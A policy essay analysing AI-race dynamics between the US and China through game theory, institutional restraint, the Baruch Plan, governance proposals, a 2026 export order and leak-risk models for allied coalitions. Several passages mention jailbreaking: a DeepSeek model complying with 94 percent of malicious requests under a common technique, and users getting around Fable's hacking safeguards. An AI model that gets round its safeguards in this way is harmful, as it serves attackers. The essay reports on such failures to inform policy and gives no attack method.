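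Ding could have drawn a better argument from the formula than the one he used. The enmity, *e*, is the trailing team's, since that team decides whether to gamble. Halving *e* raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead, *L*. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3 if its rival sees losing as a disaster, and 0.6 if the rival minds only half as much. Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but if they convince China that an American victory would be intolerable, they also raise *e* and cancel some of the gain. Ding's warning that the controls damage cooperation on safety fits this reasoning well.

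*L* is also the distance to the second-best team, which may be another American company rather than a Chinese one.

Better detection of theft makes a confrontation between governments less likely to go wrong, but the model implies that it could make the race itself more reckless. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a theft cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.1. If both sides know about the theft, the leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80 percent. If the leader does not notice, it keeps its safety at 1, and the thief can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.9, which leaves a risk of about 10 percent.

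All these results depend on how much a lab gains by skipping precautions. If compute largely decides who leads, as Anthropic argues elsewhere in the same paper, then a lab gains little by skipping them (*μ* is high), and a close race is less dangerous than the company fears. But if the labs are only weeks apart, skipping a few weeks of testing could still decide who wins. The model also assumes that the teams' capabilities are independent and that there is a single race with one winner. Copying violates the first assumption by bringing the teams closer together, and the actual competition has no obvious end.

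Anthropic's evidence about Chinese labs does not settle the question either. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show that the Chinese labs were less careful, or at least less open about their precautions, but not that competition was the cause, since American labs were competing just as hard.

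The two countries could also agree to be careful. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each. In Armstrong's model, this is true only under some conditions. If both sides promised complete safety, the trailing side would get 1 − *e* by keeping its promise and almost 1 − *L* by breaking it just enough to win. It would keep the promise without supervision only if *L* were at least as large as *e*, so an agreement between two nearly equal rivals would need inspections or much less enmity than they have now.

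## Restraint and institutions that could make a lead acceptable

A trailing side has less reason to gamble in a race if it can accept losing, and that depends on what it expects the winner to do. G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that a dominant state can make its power less frightening by accepting institutions that limit how it can use that power. If he is right, the United States might keep a lead in AI and still persuade others to accept it. But most of his evidence concerns American allies, and the best-known American attempt to bind a rival failed.

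### The bargain after a great war

Realists expected NATO and similar alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, set out to explain why they hadn't. The fuller version of his theory, *After Victory* (2000), starts with a state that has just won a great war and is now much stronger than the rest. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them.

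To calm both fears, the leader agrees to act through shared rules and organizations. It gives up some freedom to act alone and some of the gains it could extract at the height of its power. The weaker states commit to the same institutions, although they might have got better terms by holding out. In return, the leader needs less coercion to get its way, and the order may outlast the leader's advantage. Through NATO, for example, the United States promised to defend Western Europe and stationed troops there, which made the promise harder to abandon. The Europeans accepted American leadership and got a regular say in how the alliance worked.

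Ikenberry compares an order based on restraint and institutions to a constitution. Constitutional orders "limit the returns to power", he writes, meaning that they reduce what a party can gain by winning. The loser of an election accepts defeat because the winner cannot use one victory to rule forever.

The leader's promise of restraint still has to be believable. Institutions help because governments and armies build their plans around them, which makes leaving harder every year. It also helps if the leader is an open democracy, because foreign governments can see its policies coming and lobby against them. Ikenberry thinks autocracies find it much harder to make believable promises. Britain's attempt to arrange a general security guarantee in 1815 failed largely because the governments involved could not make binding commitments. The most visible example was Tsar Alexander, whose foreign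 policy was personal and eccentric.

Ikenberry expects a wider power gap to make the bargain easier, because the leader has more to offer and the weaker states have more to fear. But he adds that weaker states may prefer to wait if they expect the leader to decline.

A variation on the bargaining example shows how much this matters. Suppose that without a deal the leader takes 0.7 of the benefits for as long as its lead lasts, and the split then returns to 0.5. While the terms are unequal, enforcing and resisting them costs each side 0.05 a year. A deal would instead fix the leader's share for 20 years. If the lead would have lasted *T* years, both sides gain from any fixed share between

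0.5 + 0.0075T and 0.5 + 0.0125T

A settlement that both sides would accept gives the leader a share between 0.575 and 0.625 for a lead of 10 years, and between 0.515 and 0.525, hardly more than half, for a lead of 2 years. A short lead therefore gains the leader very little in a lasting settlement. The two sides also have to agree on how long the lead would last. If Washington expected 10 years and Beijing expected 2, the least Washington would accept would be more than the most Beijing would concede.

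### Whether institutions can hold a strong state

Realists doubt that institutions can restrain a state strong enough to ignore them. They argue that the leader can drop its restraint whenever it becomes inconvenient, so a weaker state would be foolish to rely on it. Waltz gave international institutions almost no independent role, and John Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO would decay without the Soviet Union.

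Ikenberry replies that relations among the Western democracies stayed open and cooperative after 1991, and that cooperation grew in some areas. He thinks the ties are now so deep that cheating on any one agreement hardly matters. But Wohlforth would expect the same calm simply because the United States was too strong to balance against, so we can't tell from the survival of the alliances which of them is right.

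Ikenberry also concedes that the United States tried to lock other countries into the postwar institutions while keeping as much freedom of action as possible for itself. His evidence is also limited to three settlements, those of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and only the last comes close to his model. J. M. Roberts complained in a review, *Pushing Restraint* (2001), that the book needed more history.

The record since then is mixed. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the approval of the UN Security Council and over the objections of France and Germany, yet NATO survived. When Ikenberry reassessed his argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), he had to consider the Iraq war, the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The war and the assault are awkward for his argument because the leading state itself was resisting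 the limits that institutions placed on it. Institutions seem to make it more damaging for a leading state to break its promises, but they don't stop a president who is willing to accept the damage.

Promises to adversaries look even weaker than promises to allies. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 after a change of president. An ally has friends in Congress, American bases on its soil and decades of joint planning to protect it from such a reversal, while Iran had none of these protections and China has few.

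Ikenberry claims one success with a rival, arguing that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit Soviet weakness. That may have eased the decision, but the Soviet Union was also running out of money and losing control of its allies. By the end of 1991 it no longer existed, and that outcome would not encourage the Chinese Communist Party to try the same bargain.

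### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to place its atomic monopoly under international control. The idea came from the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal report, and Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants among many countries, so if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own.

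Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman chose as his negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan caused much of the trouble. Countries would first accept the treaty, open their territory to surveys and inspection, and hand control of their uranium to the authority. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones, and share its remaining knowledge of how to make them, but Baruch set no date for these steps.

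Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy their stocks within three months. Inspection would come later, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. That month, while the talks continued, the US Navy held two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. At the end of December the commission endorsed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the approach could not work without Soviet agreement.

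Moscow had good reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. The plan would have stopped the Soviet project years before it could produce a bomb. American scientists would still have known how to build one after the United States gave up its arsenal, so the United States could have rearmed much faster if the agreement collapsed. Countries friendly to Washington would probably have dominated the authority, and without its veto the Soviet Union could not have blocked a punishment. Inspectors traveling through the closed country could also have revealed industrial sites that American bomber crews were struggling to locate.

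Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already determined to have his own bomb. But the United States never tested whether he would accept a more even exchange, such as one in which it scrapped some of its nine bombs as each group of mines came under international control.

That kind of exchange would be harder with AI models. Inspectors could watch workers dismantle a bomb, but nobody can prove that a lab has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Chips would be easier to trade away in stages because inspectors can count them.

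The failure partly fits Ikenberry's theory. He expects autocracies to have trouble making binding promises, and the Soviet Union was a very closed autocracy. China's government has the same trouble, so the theory is least useful to advocates of an AI lead in China's case, where they most need it.

### What three AI proposals would bind

The AI proposals differ greatly in what they would stop the leader from doing. To join Amodei's coalition and share in its chips and other benefits, a country would need safeguards against AI-backed tyranny at home. His examples include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and limits on government purchases of bulk personal data.

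If the United States kept to these terms, it could no longer withhold chips from a member or turn such weapons on its own citizens. But Amodei describes no court, vote or inspectorate that could overrule Washington, and he sets no limits on what members could do to nonmembers. He plans to make staying out less and less attractive, which is close to the opposite of the accommodation Monteiro recommends.

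Anthropic has already shared benefits on a small scale through Project Glasswing, its early-access program for Claude Mythos Preview. The program had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). None of the organizations was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

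William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the United States, which could have built a global satellite network alone, chose in 1964 to own one jointly with its allies. The United States wanted to beat the Soviet Union quickly in the space race and gain influence in developing countries. It began with 60.1 percent of the votes in the new organization, Intelsat, and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent.

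Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. On subjects such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

The allies accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. New agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and ended American management of the system by 1979. This is good evidence that a technological leader will sometimes give up later control to gain early speed and support, but it is not evidence about rivals. American negotiators kept the talks away from the United Nations partly because they feared Soviet delays, and the Soviet Union launched its own, much smaller system in 1971.

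MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), although he expects many of its details to be wrong. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it approved.

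The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what rules it must follow, and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15 percent, which with the United States' share makes 67 percent, just enough to meet the two-thirds threshold. The United States could therefore block any decision but could not make a major one alone.

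The plan also includes physical limits, because a government that controlled AGI might ignore a vote. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers. If engineers can make it work, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could assemble them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These limits answer the realist objection better than a treaty could, since a state that holds only part of the weights cannot leave with a working model. They would also make the project harder to run and might make it harder to secure.

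China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse to accept it as one. The draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Non-member countries that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

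For China, this arrangement is much like the Baruch Plan. China would have to stop its most advanced work and accept inspection, while the United States kept building through a project in which it held most of the votes. Even if China bought every share on offer, it would have less than the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. MacAskill also tells American readers, in text that Chinese officials can read, that the arrangement would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI".

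OpenAI's idea gives China a more equal formal position but is much vaguer. In May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led governance body with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He suggested building it by connecting CAISI, the American testing center, with similar institutes abroad.

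Lehane did not say what the United States would have to stop doing. The nuclear comparison is discouraging here, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections bind countries without nuclear weapons far more tightly than those that have them. A similar body for AI could set safety standards for everyone and leave the American lead untouched. That might make the lead safer, but Beijing still would not know how Washington planned to use it. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

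Controlling the standards is also a form of power. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum on how to test models, while the French president, Emmanuel Macron, described a platform on which democracies would define the standards. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned that owning and enforcing the standards was a way to become "unassailable" in other countries. His company competes with OpenAI, but Ikenberry would agree that leaders use institutions to control others as well as to restrain themselves.

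MacCarthy and Schonander make a much more modest proposal. They want American and Chinese experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining or binding commitments. Neither side would have to move first, which avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Such an exchange could reduce accidents, but it would not restrain the leader.

### The June 2026 export order

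On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been released three days earlier and was available to hundreds of millions of people.

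The government worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the White House called the ban a last resort after a trusted partner, later identified as Amazon, raised concerns. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

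Washington let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on July 1. In mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American users. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic made an offer.

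Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the ban turned the order's voluntary testing framework into a licensing system, because other companies now knew what might happen if they refused a request. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but OpenAI confirmed the request.

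The government finished the framework in August but kept it secret, so allies could not plan around its rules. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare) that outsiders still could not tell whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Two days after the ban, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it was "never a good idea to have one option". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) also quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Chinese open models will be an attractive backup for some uses. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

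But the allies did not turn away from Washington. Before the ban, the European Commission had announced a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology. At the G7 summit five days after the ban, European leaders avoided a public quarrel and asked for closer cooperation. Ikenberry would expect this, since weaker states that fear abandonment have more reason to bind the leader through institutions. Leicht's explanation, which is closer to Wohlforth's, is that no other country has enough data centers or chips to make Washington reconsider.

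The ban also exposed a weakness in any offer to share the benefits of AI. A country that uses an American model through an API depends on Washington's continued permission, whereas nobody can take back open weights it has downloaded. If Washington could cut off Canada and the European Union without warning, China would take a much greater risk by giving up its own frontier models in return for American access.

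Forethought's project would only partly solve this. Splitting the weights would stop the United States from taking the AI for itself. But if any founder could use the shutdown switches alone, the United States could still turn the system off for everyone. Its partners would therefore be better protected against domination than against abandonment.

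## Coalition size and the risk of leaks

New members bring a coalition chips, equipment, researchers and customers, and they make its rules look less purely American. They also bring more laboratories, officials and contractors who know its secrets, which raises the risk of leaks. How serious this trade-off is depends mostly on what the members share. For example, an ally that holds part of a model's weights is harder to abandon, but thieves could also target that ally to steal them.

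### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that every member of a coalition holds the same secret, and that each has an independent 3 percent chance of leaking it in any year. The secret survives only if every member keeps it. With *n* members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

| Members | Chance of a leak within a year | Average wait for the first leak | Risk added by one more member |
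|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | 33 years | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 14% | 7 years | 2.6 points |
| 12 | 31% | 3.3 years | 2.1 points |
| 30 | 60% | 1.7 years | 1.2 points |

The 3 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. As the last column shows, each new member adds less risk than the one before, because the secret is more likely to have leaked already. The risk of leaks therefore gives a small coalition good reason to turn away applicants, but gives a large one little reason to do so.

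The risk of a leak grows with time in the same way as it grows with the number of members. Five members are as likely to leak a secret within one year as one member is within five years. A secret that matters for only six months is therefore much easier to keep, and twelve members would have a 17 percent chance of leaking it in that time. This makes model weights easier to protect, because they lose much of their value within a year.

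Sharing model weights with a new member is worthwhile only if its contribution outweighs the added risk of theft. In the earlier example, a theft cut an 18-month lead to 2 months. If the leader shares its weights with one partner, the added risk reduces its expected lead by about half a month each year (2.9 percent of the 16 months a theft would take away). The Netherlands would easily be worth that, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But much of what allies contribute doesn't require sharing secrets with them. ASML, for example, can sell its machines to the coalition's chipmakers without anyone in the Netherlands holding an American model's weights.

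### Careless members and common standards

In practice, some members are more careful than others. If eleven members each have a 1 percent risk of leaking, the combined risk of a leak is about 10 percent. Adding a twelfth member with a 15 percent risk raises the total to 24 percent, so that member adds more risk than the other eleven combined.

An intelligence service with few good spies and hackers would target the member that was easiest to steal from. If it could mount only one serious operation a year, and its chances of success against each member were those same percentages, the coalition's annual risk would be 15 percent, the figure for the easiest target. Adding members that were more careful would not change that risk.

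The coalition's leader may be the member most likely to lose secrets, because it has the most secrets and the most people who know them. If American labs had a 10 percent chance of losing a secret each year, adding four allies with a 1 percent risk each would raise the total only to about 14 percent.

Shared security standards can offset the risk added by many new members. Thirty members with a 1 percent risk each have a combined risk of 26 percent, less than twelve members at 3 percent each. Membership also gives the leader some leverage over standards. In 2024, G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and give up its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. But twelve members would each have to cut their risk to about 0.25 percent to match a single member at 3 percent. And if the standards led all members to buy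 the same security software, one flaw could expose them all.

### The wartime atomic partnership

Britain and the United States tried both sharing and withholding atomic bomb research. Late in 1942, American officials decided they no longer needed British help and stopped sharing most of their results. Britain stopped sending scientists, which slowed the American project, and a British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal lacked information it needed. British officials considered building a bomb alone, but they estimated that it would take up to five years and 20,000 workers, and decided to seek American cooperation again first.

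Roosevelt and Churchill signed the resulting agreement on August 19, 1943 (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Neither country could give atomic information to a third party without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the problem would exchange everything they knew, but a joint committee would decide case by case what to share about the design and operation of large plants. An AI coalition could also set different sharing rules for different types of information.

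About twenty of the British scientists who joined the Manhattan Project worked at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs. American officials accepted British assurances that he was reliable, although he had been spying for Moscow since 1941. Fuchs did valuable calculations on implosion, but he was also the coalition's worst leak.

In September 1944, about a month after Fuchs reached Los Alamos, Roosevelt and Churchill were worried about a different physicist, Niels Bohr of Denmark. They agreed to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal*. Bohr wanted to tell Moscow about the bomb openly, in the hope of an agreement to control it.

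The case gives the leak model only partial support. Without the British, the Soviet Union would not have had its best source at Los Alamos. But the other known Soviet spies there, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, were Americans, so an all-American project would have leaked too.

### What excluding Britain achieved

In July 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing most atomic information with any other country. Roosevelt's promises to Britain gave it little protection because few members of Congress knew about them. Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that the Quebec Agreement had been too secret to reveal, so neither country had ever considered ratifying it (Hansard 1954).

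The partnership was already failing by then. A State Department memorandum by Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the dispute. In November 1945 President Truman and Prime Minister Clement Attlee had signed a statement supporting "full and effective cooperation". When Attlee asked for help with Britain's planned plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. American officials also hesitated to help build reactors in a country that would be badly exposed in another war. Attlee complained that the Americans seemed much more willing to cooperate on uranium, which benefited them, than on anything that would benefit Britain.

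Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos with the British mission, led the design work. The United States agreed to share weapons information again in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The twelve-year cutoff had not stopped the British program, but it had denied Washington most of its influence over that program.

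Britain would probably have had a bomb program even without the McMahon Act. Arneson's chronology shows that Britain announced its plutonium reactors before Congress passed the law. British leaders also wanted a bomb for prestige, and because they feared that the United States might one day leave them to face Moscow alone. Exclusion did make the British project slower and more independent.

Exclusion did not stop the leaks either. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the new atomic research center, and kept passing secrets to Moscow. His arrest in February 1950 wrecked talks about restoring the partnership.

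Britain also had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under an interim arrangement of 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it could use while the American program ran short, which was a large part of why Washington reopened negotiations in late 1947. In January 1948 the United States obtained most of the ore and agreed to exchange information in selected areas, eventually nine. Arneson concedes that the United States shared less in practice than Britain wanted. A country that shuts out a partner controlling a scarce input risks running short of it, and an AI leader would have to consider this in dealing with the Netherlands or Taiwan.

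Excluding a country makes a secret safer only if

p > x × p′

where *p* is the country's annual risk of leaking as a member, *x* is the chance that it builds its own version if excluded, and *p′* is the annual risk that this version leaks. With *p* at 3 percent, *x* at 60 percent and *p′* at 5 percent, exclusion gains nothing, and the coalition has lost a partner. The formula is too harsh on exclusion when the outsider's version would be much worse than the leader's, since losing it would then do less damage.

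### CoCom and leaks from outside

Adding members to a coalition formed to keep goods from a rival can reduce the total risk of leaks, because any country that makes the goods and stays outside could supply them to the rival.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the Cold War's main example of a coalition to control exports. From 1950 to 1994, its members agreed in Paris on lists of arms and technology that they would not sell to communist countries. By the end, its 17 members were all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

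Some leaks came from within member countries. The companies behind the Toshiba sale, which gave the Soviet Union better machines for milling submarine propellers, got their export license by describing simpler equipment than they shipped. Western governments learned of the sale only because an employee of a trading firm wrote to CoCom in 1985, after the machines had reached a Soviet shipyard. Other goods traveled through countries outside the group. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer that a smuggler was sending to the Soviet Union via South Africa.

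From 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents describing a large, organized Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. Coalition members also disagreed about how strict export controls should be. The United States wanted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra controls in 1957 because it wanted the trade.

CoCom could survive its leaks because a leak of goods is usually a partial loss. The Soviet Union got Toshiba's machines, but not a machine-tool industry like Japan's. The overall effect of the controls is hard to judge, because Soviet electronics stayed years behind Western electronics but central planning would have held them back anyway.

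### What members can safely share

The chance of at least one leak is the right measure only when one leak is enough to lose everything. This is the case for information that anyone can copy, but not for things a rival has to take one at a time.

| What members share | What one leak gives a rival | What the leader can do afterwards | Added risk from more members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The diverted chips | Stop further shipments | Low |
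| Access to a hosted model | Some of the model's answers | Close the account | Low |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of what a model can do | Fix any flaws they reveal | Low, with exceptions |
| Research methods | Better training for all its later models | Very little | High |
| Weights | The finished model | Very little | High |

If smugglers divert 1 percent of the chips in every member country, the rival gets 1 percent of the coalition's chips, whether the coalition has five members or thirty. A careless member can raise that share, but only by losing its own chips.

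Hosted access carries a similar risk of leaks. If each of the 150 organizations in Anthropic's early-access program had a 3 percent chance of letting an outsider in each year, the chance of at least one leak a year would be 99 percent. But the damage would be limited, because the intruder would get only the answers it could collect before Anthropic closed the account. Those answers could still help it distill the model or attack somebody's network.

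Leaked evaluation results might even do some good by helping a rival judge the lead correctly. The main exception is a report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards or describes an unfixed software flaw.

If methods or weights leak, the rival gets the whole secret and the leader cannot take it back. Stolen weights are more useful at first than stolen methods, but they become outdated. A method that halves the computing power needed for training would help the rival's training as much as doubling its chips, and it would also help with every later model. Researchers also carry methods in their heads, so the risk of a method leaking probably depends more on how many people know it than on how many countries are in the coalition.

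Engineers could make the risk of a leak depend less on the number of members by splitting the model's weights into parts. In the Forethought project, assembling the model would take the parts held by six of the nine founders. If thieves had an independent 3 percent chance of getting each part in a year, they would have about a one in 18 million chance of getting at least six. That figure applies only to stored copies, because a data center needs the working weights to run the model, and a thief could take them there.

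Hosted access is safest for the leader when the model runs in the leader's own country, but allies that fear being cut off are safer if it runs in theirs. OpenAI and G42 announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi in 2025. If such a site runs a frontier model, the weights have to be there, so an agreement to share chips also becomes an agreement to share weights.

### The G7 talks and Pax Silica

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France on June 17, 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led AI coalition. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei proposed structured access to frontier models and trade in chips and components that excludes China. He also wanted cooperation against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a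 coalition, although the US government had cut Canadians off from Anthropic's newest models five days earlier. The leaders made no binding commitments, but POLITICO reports that the G7 planned a ministerial meeting for September to work on common standards.

Sharing chips and structured access carries a relatively low risk of leaks, so a coalition limited to them could be large. In his June essay, Amodei also wants members to cooperate on classified computing and AI-driven research. This is compatible with his hope for a worldwide coalition only if that cooperation is limited to a few members.

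Washington already leads a broader group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that names like Pax Romana refer to peace under a dominant power, and expresses doubt that AI has had any stabilizing effect so far.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded Pax Silica in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Japan and South Korea make advanced chips, Australia has critical minerals, and Britain contributes to standards and intelligence (Fortune, 2025). An expert at the National University of Singapore told Fortune that a small founding group would find it easier to coordinate on sensitive issues.

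Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that ten new partners joined Pax Silica at a summit in June, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Panama and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers the group promising but lists the common criticisms that it is nonbinding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. A broad membership helps the group serve its original purpose. For example, Kazakhstan is useful for tracking chip shipments because it borders both Russia and China, but that location would make it a strange choice to hold an American lab's model weights.

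The State Department has tried to make chips harder to divert as the group grows. It offered up to $50 million for a system that would verify cargo cryptographically and flag risky shipments, starting in Panama. Applications closed in August, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money.

On November 15, ten Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which deals more directly with secrets. The signatories were the United States, the other six founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), they agreed on a shared definition of sensitive technology that includes software, knowledge and production processes. They also planned five working groups, including one on technology security,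 but the declaration creates no treaty obligations.

If all 25 signatories held the same secret, the simple model would give a 53 percent chance of a leak each year. With ten, the chance falls to 26 percent. But this comparison makes the smaller group look safer than it is, because the ten countries have very different security services and ties to China. The declaration doesn't commit them to share any methods or weights. Its value will depend on whether the working groups produce standards that members enforce before anyone shares more with them.

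### Allied export controls

The San Francisco group is small enough for a coalition that needs to keep secrets, but two of the countries most important for withholding goods did not sign. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them.

The most important controls have come from agreements among fewer countries. Early in 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Few countries can make this equipment, so the three could cover most of the market without a coalition as large as CoCom. But the Dutch rules took months to come into full effect, and China bought heavily in the meantime, accounting for 46 percent of ASML's sales of new machines in the third quarter of 2023.

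Amodei credits American export controls with much of the present lead. He wants them broader, tighter and better coordinated, and he asks allied democracies to consider laws like the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills before Congress. The allies' commercial interests are the main obstacle, as they were in CoCom. Washington cannot easily ask ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

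Chinese state media have attacked the coalition rather than any particular control. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that their own companies will lose customers if they shut China out. China is also offering a coalition of its own. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Like Britain's reactors, the organization was planned before the exclusion, as Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, months before Pax Silica existed. But it now gives an alternative to countries that Washington leaves out or cuts off without warning.
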